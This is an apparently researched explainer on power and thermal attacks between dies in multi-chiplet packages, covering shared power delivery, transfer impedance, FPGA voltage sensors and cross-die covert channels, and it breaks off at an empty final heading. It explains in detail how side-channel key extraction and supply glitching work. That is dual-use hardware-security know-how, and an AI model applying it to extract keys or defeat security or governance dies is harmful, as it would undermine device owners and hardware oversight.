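# Power and Thermal Attacks Between Dies in One Chip Package

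## What do the dies in one package share?

In a power or thermal attack between dies, one piece of silicon senses or disturbs another through the supply current or heat path they share, rather than through a data connection. A *die* is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a *package* is the housing that joins it to a circuit board. Processor packages usually held one die in the past, but many now hold several. Engineers call a die designed for such a package a *chiplet*. The reasons for the change are mostly commercial. Small dies are cheaper to produce without defects, and a designer can buy them from different companies and mix old manufacturing processes with new ones, as Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues explain in *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-die packages.

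Suppose that a small *security die* in such a package holds a secret key, which it uses to sign messages. A few millimetres away, a much larger *compute die* does the main work, such as AI calculations, and draws most of the power. The compute die runs whatever code its user loads, and this user wants the key. No wire carries the key out of the security die, which accepts only a few narrow requests, such as a request to sign a message. The key's safety then depends on what connects the two dies apart from data wires.

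### Side by side and stacked

Engineers assemble dies in two basic ways. In *2.5D* integration, the dies lie side by side on an *interposer*, a layer of wiring that connects them to each other and to the package underneath. The interposer is often a passive slice of silicon, with wires but no transistors, and vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias carry power and ground up through it to the dies. In *3D* integration, the dies are stacked.

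Large AI chips now use both at once. AMD's MI455X, a 2026 accelerator, has eight compute dies, four on top of each of two base dies that hold cache and internal wiring. The base dies connect sideways to each other, to two input-output dies and to twelve memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* reports that AMD now puts small slivers of silicon only where dies need dense connections, instead of a silicon interposer under the whole chip. A full interposer runs into limits on how large a piece of silicon the factory can print. Nvidia does not stack its compute dies on base dies in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes a board Nvidia displayed, on which the Rubin chip appears to have two compute dies, eight memory stacks and one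 or two input-output dies.

Dies in the same package are always close together. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* lists the package of AMD's earlier MI300X as 76.8 by 72.0 millimetres, so no two dies in it can be more than about 105 millimetres apart, and neighbouring dies are far closer.

### The common supply and the common heat path

Current reaches a transistor by a long route. It starts at a voltage regulator, crosses the metal planes of the circuit board, enters the package through solder bumps, climbs through the interposer and spreads over a metal grid on the die. Capacitors along the way hold small reserves of charge. The whole route is the *power delivery network*, or PDN, and one supply voltage together with its conductors is a *rail*. Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025), in *ChipletQuake*, treat the interposer and the tiny bumps between it and the dies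 as part of this network too. Two dies in one package may have any of the following in common:

- the regulator, and with it the board's planes and its large capacitors;
- a rail inside the package, with the bumps, vias and interposer wiring that carry it;
- the ground conductors, through which current returns, and which two dies can share even where their supply voltages differ;
- the silicon or other material beneath them, along with the electric and magnetic fields in the narrow space between them;
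- the heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat from all the dies to the cooler, and in a stack the neighbouring die itself, since heat from one has to pass through another to get out.

When the current in one die changes, the voltage on any conductors it shares with its neighbour shifts slightly, because those conductors have resistance and inductance. Heat from one die also changes its neighbour's temperature, but more slowly.

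How much two dies share varies widely. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* (Miketic, Dhananjay and Salman, 2023) reports that chiplets very commonly have their own regulators, often inside the interposer. Separate regulators remove one shared part but leave others, and the total current into the package still rises and falls with the work of every die. Monfared and colleagues describe the dies of AMD's multi-die reconfigurable chips as having independent power delivery, with power and ground routed through the interposer, but their method for checking one die for tampering from another senses the supply network that the dies still share. A designer who wants to know whether a security die is electrically separate from another die therefore can't rely on the word "independent" in a product description, and has to trace the whole route,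 including the ground, back to the point where the two dies' paths meet.

### Side channels, covert channels and fault injection

An attacker can use a shared supply or heat path in three ways.

A *side channel* is an unintended leak of information through a physical effect. The glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers inferring a secret from effects such as variation in power use while a program runs. The usual example is a chip that encrypts data. Its transistors draw current when they switch, and how many switch depends partly on the key. An attacker can record the supply current or voltage over many encryptions, compare the recordings with what each possible key would have produced, and keep the key that fits best. This requires no mistake by the victim, who doesn't know the recordings are being made.

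A *covert channel* needs two cooperating parties. Suppose a malicious program on a protected die has obtained a password but has no permission to send it anywhere. It computes hard for a moment to signal a 1 and idles to signal a 0. A second program, on another die with a connection to the outside world, records the small changes in voltage or temperature and decodes the bits. Miketic and colleagues distinguish this deliberate transmission from a side channel, which leaks information during normal operation. Covert channels are easier to build because the sender cooperates, but they are less alarming on their own because the attacker must already have code running next to the secret. A fast covert channel is good evidence of a strong physical connection, but it doesn't show that a key will leak without a deliberate sender.

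In *fault injection*, by contrast, the attacker deliberately causes errors in a circuit, for instance with a *glitch*, a short disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, gives an example from secure start-up. A chip computes the signature of its firmware and halts if it doesn't match the correct value. A glitch during the comparison can make the chip skip the check and load firmware it should have refused. According to a 2024 entry in the GCVE vulnerability database, a voltage glitch during start-up gave access to the memory of several families of Microchip microcontrollers even when their security bit was set.

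*SoK* (2025), an introduction to the field, traces the idea of breaking encryption with hardware faults to a theoretical model from 1997. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) classifies faults by how long they last: transient faults spoil a single execution, persistent faults such as a flipped memory bit remain until something overwrites them, and permanent faults damage the hardware. A brief dip in a shared power supply would most likely cause a transient fault, which can be enough for an attack if it occurs during a signature check. Attackers traditionally needed physical access to the device to inject faults, but the same paper notes that some kinds of fault injection work from a distance. This matters here because a neighbouring die is already inside the package.

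Blocking data access between two dies does not stop side channels, covert channels or fault injection through the power supply. Access control uses a circuit on the connection to check whether the sender of each request may read that address or use that function. The listener in a side channel can read a sensor on its own die without sending a forbidden request. A covert channel, as NIST's *covert channel* entry defines it, violates the security policy without either party exceeding its access permissions. An attacker who injects a fault through the supply only has to draw current, which every circuit does.

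*Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) draws the same lesson, that logical isolation does not imply isolation from side channels, from earlier work in which one chip sensed the activity of another on the same circuit board. Access control is still indispensable, since without it the attacker could read the key directly, but the requests it permits can help an attacker. Side-channel analysis generally requires the victim to repeat the secret operation many times, preferably on inputs the attacker knows and at moments the attacker can roughly predict. A security die that signs whatever the compute die sends it meets all of these conditions. Limiting the number or rate of signatures therefore restricts the measurements an attacker can collect, which a ban on reading the key does not do.

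### Three attackers

How dangerous any of this is depends on who is attacking, and the literature has at least three different people in mind.

One kind of attacker can only run code on the compute die. Examples are a customer who rents an accelerator by the hour and a criminal who has broken into the machine over the network. Choosing the workload gives them some control over how much current the compute die draws and when. They cannot touch the board or change the silicon, and they may not be able to read the machine's voltage and temperature monitors.

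Another kind of attacker supplies one of the dies. A company that assembles a package buys chiplets from other firms, usually without seeing their designs, and Vashistha and colleagues point out that the factory that makes a chiplet can also alter it. A malicious die can contain a sensor built for the attack, in the best possible position to pick up signals from the other dies. Di Natale and colleagues add a variant in which the die is not malicious when it leaves the factory, but someone later takes it over through its firmware. They consider a communication die whose antenna picks up signals from its neighbour, and in simulation they recovered a key this way. The simulation used simplified materials and geometry and left out the capacitors that a real power supply would have, and they say it proves only that some signal can leak. The supplier of a malicious die is still a serious attacker,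 because it can hide a sensor before the package is assembled.

The third attacker has physical possession of the board. An owner can open the machine, attach instruments, replace the regulator or the cooling, and take as long as necessary. Miketic and colleagues describe an attacker of this kind who runs code on the secure die and measures the power draw of the whole package, or who goes into the interposer to find the regulator that feeds only the secure die. Most security dies protect their owner, but a *governance die* is a security die that enforces rules on the owner, for example by stopping the machine from running without a licence. The person with physical access may then also choose the code on the compute die.

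An attacker can hold more than one of these positions, and results for one may not hold for another. A defence that stops a cloud customer may do nothing against an owner who can alter the hardware. An attack that requires a modified regulator is not a threat from a customer who has no physical access to the machine.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from FPGAs

Most measurements between dies come from *FPGAs*, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The larger FPGAs from AMD (formerly Xilinx) consist of several dies side by side on a silicon interposer, and AMD calls each die a *super logic region*. These chips suit such experiments well because a researcher can build a sensor on one die and a victim circuit on the next, move or resize either, and repeat the experiment on a packaged commercial product without opening it.

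A user can build the sensor from ordinary digital logic, even if the cloud provider has blocked access to the official voltage monitors. A *ring oscillator* is a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth at a speed that depends on voltage and temperature, so counting its cycles gives a rough reading of both. A *time-to-digital converter* sends a signal down a chain of gates and records how far it gets in a fixed time, which turns small changes in gate delay into numbers.

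Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2019), in *Reading Between the Dies*, were the first to use this freedom across dies. They sent signals from transmitters on one die to ring oscillators on another, using five FPGAs, one in the laboratory and four in the Amazon and Huawei clouds. The fastest channel, on the laboratory board, carried 4.6 megabits per second with 97.6% accuracy. No customer was at risk at the time, because both providers gave each FPGA to a single user. But the experiment showed that putting two users on separate dies would not be enough to isolate them. Giechaskiel and colleagues think the shared power distribution is the cause, so they suspect that FPGAs combined with ordinary processors have the same weakness.

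Users of an AI accelerator have much less control over the hardware than users of an FPGA. They submit programs that run on fixed circuits, cannot add their own circuits, and can read only the sensors that the manufacturer and operator expose. These limits restrict receiving signals far more than sending them. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer showed in *Cross-board Power-Based FPGA, CPU, and GPU Covert Channels* that CPUs and GPUs can signal to an FPGA through a shared power supply unit. Fixed circuits can therefore disturb a supply, but the receiver in those experiments was still an FPGA. This makes FPGA results a better guide to how someone renting an accelerator might disturb a security die than to how they might eavesdrop on it. The supplier of a malicious die does not have these limits and can build a ring oscillator into the silicon.

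## How does one die's current change another die's voltage?

When two dies share conductors, a change in one die's current shifts the supply voltage at both. How far it shifts depends on the resistance and inductance of the shared conductors, and on the size and speed of the current change.

### The path of the current

The last voltage regulator on the path produces the voltage that the transistors use, often about 0.8 volts. *Heterogeneous 3-D stacking, can we have the best of both (technology) worlds* (Madden, 2013) gives the dimensions of the connections inside an early multi-die FPGA from Xilinx, where Madden was a vice president. Solder balls about 1 millimetre apart connect the board to the package, bumps about 0.2 millimetres apart connect the package to the interposer, and *microbumps* 0.04 millimetres apart connect the interposer to the dies. The interposer has four layers of metal.

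*ReVolt* (Sharma, Kanani and colleagues, 2026) uses the following values to model 25 chiplets on an interposer. A milliohm (mΩ) is a thousandth of an ohm, and a picohenry (pH) is a trillionth of a henry, the unit of inductance.

| Part | Resistance | Inductance | Capacitance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One microbump | 30.9 mΩ | 11.1 pH | |
| One bump between interposer and package | 14.3 mΩ | 11.0 pH | |
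| Package wiring | 0.166 mΩ | 21 pH | |
| Package capacitors | 0.16 mΩ | 1.41 pH | 240 microfarads |
| On-die capacitors | | | 335 nanofarads per mm² |

A single microbump has far more resistance than the package wiring, but the current divides among many microbumps. About 3,900 fit under a chiplet 2.5 millimetres on a side. If a quarter of them carried the supply voltage, that quarter would have a combined resistance of about 0.03 milliohms. These microbumps serve only the die above them, whereas several dies can share the package wiring and its capacitors.

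The ground conductors on the return path also add resistance and inductance. A transistor responds to the difference between its supply and ground voltages, so a rise in the ground voltage has the same effect as a fall in the supply voltage.

### Resistive and inductive drop

The voltage lost along a conductor has two parts, which Zhu, Guo and colleagues, in *PowerScout*, a tool for simulating power delivery networks, write as

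V = I·R + L·(dI/dt)

where I is the current, R the resistance, L the inductance and dI/dt the rate at which the current changes. The first term, the resistive or *IR drop*, lasts as long as the current flows. A die that works hard for a full second lowers the voltage for a full second.

The inductive term depends only on how fast the current is changing. An inductor resists a sudden rise in current, so the voltage beyond it dips until the current reaches the level the die needs. This dip can be deeper than the steady drop that follows it. When the die goes idle and its current falls, the inductive term changes sign and the voltage briefly overshoots. According to Zhu and colleagues, information leaks mainly through the inductive term because switching logic gates keep the current changing, while fault injection can exploit either term.

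### Fast and slow changes

A regulator that switches about a million times a second, which is typical of those discussed below, needs on the order of a microsecond to react when a die suddenly draws more current. Until then, capacitors have to supply the extra current. Those on the die respond first but hold little charge, and then the larger ones in the package and on the board take over.

Engineers summarise this behaviour as *impedance*, the ratio of the voltage change to the current change at a given frequency. Monfared and colleagues explain that the regulator and other parts outside the chip determine the impedance at low frequencies. The capacitors on the board and in the package matter most at intermediate frequencies, and the interposer and the structures on the die determine the impedance at very high frequencies.

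No capacitor works at every frequency, because its own metal has inductance. The package capacitors in the table have an impedance of about 6.6 milliohms at 100 kilohertz. The impedance falls as the frequency rises, reaching its minimum of 0.16 milliohms near 8.7 megahertz, the *resonance*, where the effects of capacitance and inductance cancel. Above resonance the inductance dominates, and the impedance rises to about 0.9 milliohms by 100 megahertz.

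A second kind of resonance occurs between a capacitor and the inductance of the conductors that feed it, and it raises the impedance to a peak. Take a die with 100 nanofarads of capacitance, fed through 10 picohenries and 1 milliohm (round numbers chosen for illustration). The capacitance and inductance resonate near 160 megahertz, where the die's impedance would be about 100 milliohms, a hundred times its value for a steady current. In a real chip the resistance of the capacitors lowers the peak, but a load that varies near such a frequency still moves the voltage much more than an equal load that varies faster or slower. The size of a current change is therefore a poor guide to the disturbance unless one also knows its timing.

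Zhu and colleagues simulated the effect of removing the small capacitors near a chip, using a model of a board with two separately packaged FPGAs. Within one FPGA, the voltage disturbance from a given current grew by up to 23 decibels, or about 14 times, at middle frequencies. It changed little at high frequencies, because the inductance of the bumps already cut the die off from the capacitors. The disturbance that a given current in one FPGA caused in the other grew by an average of about 32 decibels, or nearly 40 times, at both middle and high frequencies.

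Two dies on one interposer are probably more like the single FPGA than the pair in this respect. If they share a power rail inside the package, a fast disturbance can pass between them without reaching the board, so capacitors on the board can do little to reduce it.

### Transfer impedance

The quantity that matters for an attack between dies is the *transfer impedance*, the voltage change at one die per ampere of current change at another, at a given frequency. Let die 1 be the compute die and die 2 the security die. Then

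ΔV₁ = −(Z₁₁·ΔI₁ + Z₁₂·ΔI₂)

ΔV₂ = −(Z₂₁·ΔI₁ + Z₂₂·ΔI₂)

Z₁₁ and Z₂₂ describe how much each die disturbs its own supply. Z₂₁ is the transfer impedance from the compute die to the security die, and Z₁₂ is the one in the opposite direction.

In the simplest case, the two dies share one stretch of conductor, with impedance Zₛ, and then each has a private branch. Ignoring capacitors, both transfer impedances equal Zₛ, which includes the impedance of any shared ground. The private branches don't contribute because neither die's current flows through the other's branch. Thicker private wiring for the security die therefore makes its supply steadier against its own activity, but not against the compute die's.

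These equations assume that the network is *linear*, meaning that doubling the current doubles the voltage change and that the effects of two currents add. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a widely accepted view of power delivery networks. Linearity lets them calculate a disturbance by splitting the current into its frequencies, multiplying each by the impedance at that frequency and adding the results.

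A linear network made only of resistors, capacitors and inductors is also *reciprocal*, meaning that Z₁₂ equals Z₂₁. A one-ampere change in the compute die's current moves the security die's voltage exactly as much as the same change in the security die's current moves the compute die's voltage, even if one die is fifty times larger and has far better private wiring. Any asymmetry in how much the dies disturb each other's voltage must therefore come from their currents.

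Regulators are an exception, because they are active circuits. In the PowerScout model, a regulator strongly suppresses disturbances passing from its input to its output, but a change in its output current directly changes the current it draws at its input. Zhu and colleagues modelled a tree of regulators and disturbed one 1.2-volt supply. The disturbance was about 102 decibels weaker, a factor of more than 100,000, on a neighbouring 1.2-volt supply behind its own regulator. When they had two FPGAs share one regulator, the leakage between them rose by about 58 decibels, a factor of nearly 800. The model matched the relative difficulty of attacks in earlier experiments on the same kind of board, but not the number of measurements those attacks took, so these figures are better read as orders of magnitude.

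Transfer impedance also falls with distance. Sharma and colleagues rely on this in their design, which gives each chiplet a voltage controller that receives details only about the chiplet's four immediate neighbours. Giechaskiel and colleagues found the same trend in covert-channel experiments on real dies. They could measure the signal between every pair of dies they tested, but it was weaker when the sender and receiver were two dies apart than when they were on adjacent dies.

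### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a compute die and a security die share a path with 0.1 milliohms of resistance and 1 picohenry of inductance, values close to those of the package capacitors in the table above. The compute die starts a large calculation, and its current rises by 100 amperes in 10 nanoseconds.

- The resistive drop is 100 A × 0.0001 Ω = 10 millivolts.
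- The inductive drop is 1 pH × (100 A ÷ 10 ns) = 10 millivolts.

The security die's supply voltage falls by up to 20 millivolts while the current rises, which is 2.5% of 0.8 volts. Once the current settles, the inductive part of the drop disappears and 10 millivolts remain. If the dies had separate supply rails and shared only the ground, and the ground had half of the resistance, the steady drop would still be 5 millivolts.

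Now suppose the security die is using a secret key, and its current differs by 10 milliamperes depending on one bit of the key. Across the same 0.1 milliohms, this changes the compute die's voltage by 1 microvolt, ten thousand times less than the 10 millivolts by which the compute die changes the security die's voltage. If the 10 milliamperes appear within 1 nanosecond, the inductance adds a larger spike of 10 microvolts, still a thousand times smaller than the inductive drop the compute die causes.

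The compute die's own noise also makes it harder for an attacker to measure the signal from there. The die's supply voltage responds to its own current through Z₁₁, which includes both the shared path and the die's private branch. If that current fluctuates by just 10 milliamperes, one ten-thousandth of the step above, the voltage shifts by at least as much as the signal from the key.

A large die can therefore disturb a small one much more easily than it can detect what the small one is doing. An attacker can still average many recordings to bring a weak signal out of the noise. How well that works depends on the available delay sensors and on the victim, and simple arithmetic cannot predict it. The example also leaves out capacitors, which usually soften a fast disturbance but can amplify it near a resonance.

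### A drop measured across a whole chip

In 2019, Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier measured how far a voltage disturbance spreads in *Characterizing Power Distribution Attacks in Multi-User FPGA Environments*. They divided a small single-die FPGA, an Intel Cyclone V, between an imagined attacker and victim. The attacker's region contained many power wasters, which are circuits built to draw current rather than to compute. A grid of 46 ring oscillators, calibrated against known supply voltages, recorded the voltage at points across the die, and an oscilloscope recorded the voltage on the board.

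When the attacker's circuits switched on, the current rose by 2.5 amperes, and the voltage across a 1-microhenry inductor in the board's supply line reached 83 millivolts. By the formula V = L di/dt, that voltage corresponds to the current rising by 2.5 amperes in about 30 microseconds. The whole chip was supplied through this inductor, so the voltage dropped everywhere on the chip, regardless of distance from the attacker.

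The voltage dropped further inside the chip, and this drop depended on distance from the attacker. In the strongest attack, the voltage fell to 825 millivolts at the centre of the attacker's region and to 975 millivolts at the farthest corner of the die. With about a quarter as many power wasters, it fell to 975 millivolts at the centre and 1.05 volts at the corner. If the undisturbed supply was at its nominal 1.1 volts, the far corner lost about 125 millivolts in the strongest attack, and the 83 millivolts from the board would make up most of that. Moving the victim away from the attacker reduced only the part of the drop that arose on the die. Provelengios and colleagues concluded that separating users on the chip does not protect them from power attacks, and showed that the disturbance caused timing errors.

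The size of the board-level drop doesn't carry over to an accelerator. One microhenry is a million times the inductance in the worked example, and a large processor's supply could never tolerate that much in series. But the drop in an accelerator can still be divided into a local part that distance can reduce and a common part that it can't. The common part is the main concern for two dies that have separate wiring inside the package but share a regulator and a board plane.

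### Droop among 25 simulated chiplets

These studies contain no comparable voltage map of a multi-chiplet AI processor, but the August 2026 simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests how bad droop could become. They modelled 25 identical chiplets in a five-by-five array on a passive interposer. Each chiplet uses analogue currents to do a neural network's multiplications inside its memory arrays. The chiplets' on-die grids are not directly connected electrically, so the chiplets affect each other only through the interposer and the package beneath it.

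With every memory array fully active, the worst-affected chiplet's supply voltage fell by up to 39%. The largest drop occurred with the language model BERT and the network layout whose links between chiplets used the most power. A drop of 5 to 14% was enough to put the accuracy of the results at risk, depending on the neural network and the precision of the converters. The work aimed to prevent such drops, and its controller kept all voltages above their limits by reducing a chiplet's activity before a predicted drop.

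The 39% is weak evidence about attacks on a neighbouring die. It includes the voltage drop caused by a chiplet's own current, and the simulation had no quiet security die whose voltage would isolate the transfer impedance. All 25 chiplets worked on the same task, so their current surges could coincide, an effect that one die cannot produce alone. Analogue in-memory computing also draws current differently from a GPU's digital logic.

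The simulation is only partly verified. Sharma and colleagues extended VoltSpot, an existing tool for single dies and stacks, to cover chiplets placed side by side, and compared it with RedHawk, a commercial tool that chip designers use for final checks. The results differed by at most 2.8%, but the comparison covered only the steady resistive drop, on chiplets shrunk to 0.85 millimetres on a side. It did not test the inductive part, which matters most when current changes suddenly. The model does support the more modest claim that a chiplet's voltage depends on the currents of all the others, so its own activity is not enough to predict it.

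### Do the dies of an AMD FPGA have separate supplies?

Published accounts disagree about whether the dies have independent power supplies. Monfared and colleagues describe "independent power delivery," but Giechaskiel and colleagues write that the dies may share power rails and recommend making the supplies of different dies independent, which suggests that they are not already.

AMD's documentation supports Giechaskiel and colleagues on the main point. AMD's *UltraScale+ Power Domains* (2025) lists the supplies for the generation of FPGAs that they tested. One supply, VCCINT, powers all the configurable logic, all the routing between that logic, and the entire clock network. Memory arrays, input-output circuits and transceivers have other supplies. The supplies are divided by function, and none in the list belongs to a particular die. A reference design from the distributor Avnet, *AMD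 Virtex UltraScale+ (VU11P-VU13P) Power Tree based on onsemi Solution*, shows the same arrangement on the board for two multi-die parts, with one converter providing VCCINT at 0.85 volts and between 56.6 and 91.4 amperes.

The word "independent" may refer to the last part of the route. Madden describes vias that take power and ground straight down from the microbumps to the package, so each die can have its own vertical connections. AMD's *Silicon Interposer* (2025), a page about the newer Versal chips, lists configuration, clocks, general wiring and an on-chip network as what the interposer routes between dies. Power isn't on the list, which is consistent with separate power connections but doesn't prove them.

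So the logic of all the dies in these UltraScale+ parts runs from the same nominal rail, and in Avnet's design from the same converter. These documents do not show whether the dies' supply paths first meet in the metal of the interposer, in the package or only on the board. Giechaskiel and colleagues' measurements do not settle this either, because each reading lasted between 0.4 and 1 microsecond, long enough for a disturbance to travel through the board. The dies share a supply wherever the paths meet, but the location would affect how well fast signals pass between them.

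### How AI accelerators get their power

AI accelerators need much larger currents. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the demand of today's most advanced dies at about 700 watts, which is 875 amperes at 0.8 volts. If all that current flowed through a resistance of 0.1 milliohms, the voltage would drop by almost 90 millivolts, more than a tenth of the supply, and the conductor would turn about 77 watts into heat.

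Designers therefore carry power at a higher voltage, and so a lower current, for as much of the route as possible. Data centres now commonly distribute 48 or 54 volts to the board. One set of converters reduces this to an intermediate voltage, traditionally 12 volts, though recent designs have used 1.8 to 6.75 volts. Regulators close to the die then produce the final voltage. Some designs convert from 48 volts in a single step, but Yue and colleagues expect two stages to prevail, because a regulator next to the processor reacts faster when an AI workload jumps from near idle to full load.

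These final regulators are moving closer to the transistors. They used to sit on the board beside the package. Newer designs put them directly under the package, and some put them inside it or in its interposer. Many chips also have small regulators on the die itself. A processor can end up with many separate supplies. Zhu and colleagues cite IBM's 24-core POWER9, which takes ten different input voltages and supports hundreds of voltage domains.

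Dies can share a supply rail even when many regulators feed them. Krishnakumar (2026), in *Power-Integrity Modeling of VR Faults in High-Performance Applications*, describes a design in which many regulators feed one low-voltage plane in parallel, and GPUs and memory stacks all draw from that plane. This shortens the path to every die, which lowers the impedance, including the transfer impedance. In a simulation with 20 regulators supplying up to 400 watts, a short circuit in one regulator either pulled the shared plane up towards the 6-volt input or drew current away from the other regulators, depending on which switch had failed. Krishnakumar studied accidental faults rather than attacks, but the simulation shows that a fault in one regulator can directly affect every die on the plane.

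Commercial accelerators could follow either pattern or mix them. Chiplets very commonly have their own regulators, as noted earlier, but the large compute dies could still share a plane while a small security die has a separate regulator. That regulator would protect the security die's supply voltage well from changes on the plane. It would probably still draw from the same intermediate voltage as the compute dies' regulators, and the security die's current would return through the same ground. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Krishnakumar gives the rail map of a commercial product, and without one nobody outside the manufacturer can calculate the transfer impedance between two of the product's dies.

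## Can one die read another's activity through the shared supply?

A change in one die's current changes the voltage on its neighbour, but a program on that neighbour can detect this only if it can measure voltage. An FPGA user can build a voltage sensor from ordinary logic gates. *Sensing nanosecond-scale voltage attacks and natural transients in FPGAs* (2013) describes an early one that took readings 500 times faster than the FPGA's built-in voltage monitor.

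### How logic gates measure voltage

A logic gate passes on a signal by charging or discharging the wires and gates connected to its output. At a lower supply voltage, its transistors carry less current, so the signal takes longer to pass through. Ring oscillators and time-to-digital converters (TDCs) both measure this delay by recording how far an *edge*, a change from 0 to 1 or back, travels through their gates in a fixed time.

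A ring oscillator's counter adds one each time the signal goes round the loop. A TDC has a tap after every stage of its chain. When the clock ticks, a register captures all the taps at once, which shows how many stages the edge has passed. Both counts fall when the voltage falls.

Moini, Deric and colleagues, in *Voltage Sensor Implementations for Remote Power Attacks on FPGAs*, describe both sensors with one model. If v(V) is the speed of the edge at supply voltage V, then during a reading of length T the edge travels

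distance = ∫₀ᵀ v(V(t)) dt

and the sensor reports this distance in whole steps. Because of the integral, a reading reflects the average voltage over the whole period, and a dip followed by an equal overshoot can cancel out within it. Because of the whole steps, a change in voltage may be too small to alter a single reading at all.

### Speed and sensitivity

The sensors differ mainly in the smallest timing change they can register. A TDC's output changes when the edge gains or loses one stage, a delay on the order of 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A ring oscillator's count changes only when the edge gains or loses a full cycle, which takes about a nanosecond, 100 times as long.

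Moini, Li and colleagues tested both sensors on a research board with a single-die Xilinx FPGA in *Understanding and Comparing the Capabilities of On-Chip Voltage Sensors* (2020). They switched on circuits that waste power and recorded how each sensor responded. The last column below gives the number of runs they had to average to reach a 99% correlation with the average of 100 runs.

| Sensor | Length of one reading | Smallest slowdown that changes the reading | Runs to average |
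|---|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillator | 100 nanoseconds | 2.8% | 60 |
| Ring oscillator | 20 nanoseconds | 14.9% | 95 |
| TDC | 20 nanoseconds | 0.12% | 3 |

Simple arithmetic explains the third column. The oscillators ran at about 356 megahertz, so they completed about 36 cycles in 100 nanoseconds, and a difference of one cycle changed the reading by 2.8%. In 20 nanoseconds they completed only about seven cycles. On the same type of board, a TDC stage takes roughly 25 picoseconds, so a 20-nanosecond reading contains about 800 steps. A TDC can therefore be both fast and precise, while a ring oscillator loses precision as its readings get shorter.

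The later paper repeated the averaging test against a separate set of runs, a stricter comparison. The TDC again needed three runs, but the ring oscillator did not reach the same correlation even after 1,000.

The same paper also allows a rough conversion from slowdown to voltage. On the boards that Moini and colleagues calibrated, a drop of a few tens of millivolts slowed the gates by about 10%, so one TDC step of 0.12% corresponds to a few tenths of a millivolt. In the worked example of the previous section, the compute die lowered the security die's voltage by 10 to 20 millivolts, which a TDC would register as dozens of steps in a single reading. One bit of the key moved the compute die's voltage by 1 to 10 microvolts, far less than one step. An attacker can still detect such a small signal by averaging a great many readings, because noise moves the readings between neighbouring steps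 and a tiny shift in voltage changes how often they land on each.

The TDC's advantage over the ring oscillator is greater for brief events. On two ordinary development boards, Moini and colleagues built a circuit that charged many wires on one clock tick and then stopped. Averaged over 500 repetitions, the TDC readings showed a small dip, but the ring oscillator readings showed nothing because the dip lasted for only a small part of each ring oscillator reading. Encryption circuits also draw current in short bursts after each clock tick, so a TDC is much better than a ring oscillator for an attacker trying to recover a key.

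Ring oscillators do have the advantage of working without calibration and over a wide range of voltages. A TDC's designer has to match the length of its delay line to the clock, and a large enough voltage drop pushes the edge out of the tapped part of the line. In the 2020 experiment this happened when more than 800 power-wasting oscillators ran at once, and beyond that point the TDC's output stayed at zero however far the voltage fell.

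These tests are a better guide to the sensors than to the strength of the signal. The research board made the voltage changes larger because it had no capacitors to smooth the FPGA's supply and had a 250-milliohm resistor in the supply line to make the current easy to measure. When Moini and colleagues bypassed the resistor, the voltage drops shrank. They also found drops harder to detect on a newer FPGA whose board had its normal capacitors.

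### A finer view through repetition

An ordinary TDC takes one reading per clock cycle, so it misses how the voltage changes within the cycle. To capture those changes, the University of Massachusetts group repeated the same event 560 times and started the TDC's reading 17.857 picoseconds later each time. The 560 shifts add up to 10 nanoseconds, one cycle of their 100-megahertz clock, so they could combine the readings into a single record with 560 points per cycle. The record showed the first plunge in voltage after the power wasters switched on, then smaller ripples as the supply settled. The group could see the ripple from the chip's clock even when the chip was idle.

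*Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems*, a 2025 dissertation from the same university, describes this as a 560-fold increase in resolution, though the gain is in time, not voltage. It depends on the event happening the same way every time, at a moment the experimenter controls to within picoseconds. Moini and colleagues therefore recommend the sensor for laboratory studies. They consider it useful for side-channel work only if the attacker controls the victim circuit and can replay its operations. A security die that signs on request would let an attacker repeat the operation, but not necessarily control its exact timing, especially if the die runs from its own clock.

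### Signals between the dies of one FPGA

All of these measurements took place within one die. In the cross-die experiment mentioned earlier, Giechaskiel and colleagues used five FPGAs of the same model, the Xilinx XCVU9P, which has three dies in a row. One was on a laboratory board, two were in Amazon's cloud, and two were in Huawei's. They did not modify the boards or rely on the chips' voltage or temperature monitors.

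The sender was a set of ring oscillators that filled part of one die and served only to draw current. The standard arrangement used 12 groups of 500 on the cloud boards and eight groups of 500 on the laboratory board. The receiver, on a neighbouring die, had only 25 ring oscillators and their counters. Amazon's automatic checks rejected the simplest type of ring oscillator but accepted other types, and every type the researchers tried worked both as sender and as receiver.

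The effect on the receiver was small. In each reading of 128 clock cycles, a receiving oscillator on an Amazon board counted about 1,065 signal changes, and the count fell by a few when the sender switched on. Slow drifts in temperature and voltage could move the count by a similar amount, so a fixed threshold between "on" and "off" was unreliable.

Giechaskiel and colleagues solved this with *Manchester encoding*, which uses two readings for each bit. To send a 0, the sender idles during the first reading and draws current during the second. To send a 1, it does the reverse. The receiver only has to compare the two counts, which a slow drift affects almost equally. Fewer than 5 of the 127,875 decisions on each board were wrong, an error rate below 0.004%.

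Accuracy rose with the sender's size. With 100 oscillators in each group, the receiver decoded over 75% of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With 250, it decoded over 97%, and with 500 or more, over 99.9%. More oscillators draw more current, which causes a larger voltage drop that is easier to distinguish from noise.

The distance between dies mattered less. The signal between the two outer dies was weaker, but accuracy stayed above 99.9% on the laboratory and Amazon boards. The design software could not fit the circuits into that arrangement on the Huawei boards.

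The laboratory board showed the strongest effect, even though its sender had the fewest oscillators. Possible reasons include its faster clock, the absence of the cloud provider's own circuits, and a different voltage regulator. The experiments could not separate these explanations, so the differences between boards are weak evidence about the interposer itself. The channel is too fast for heat to be the carrier, since the thermal channels on FPGAs that Giechaskiel and colleagues review carried less than one bit per second.

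### How fast the channel runs

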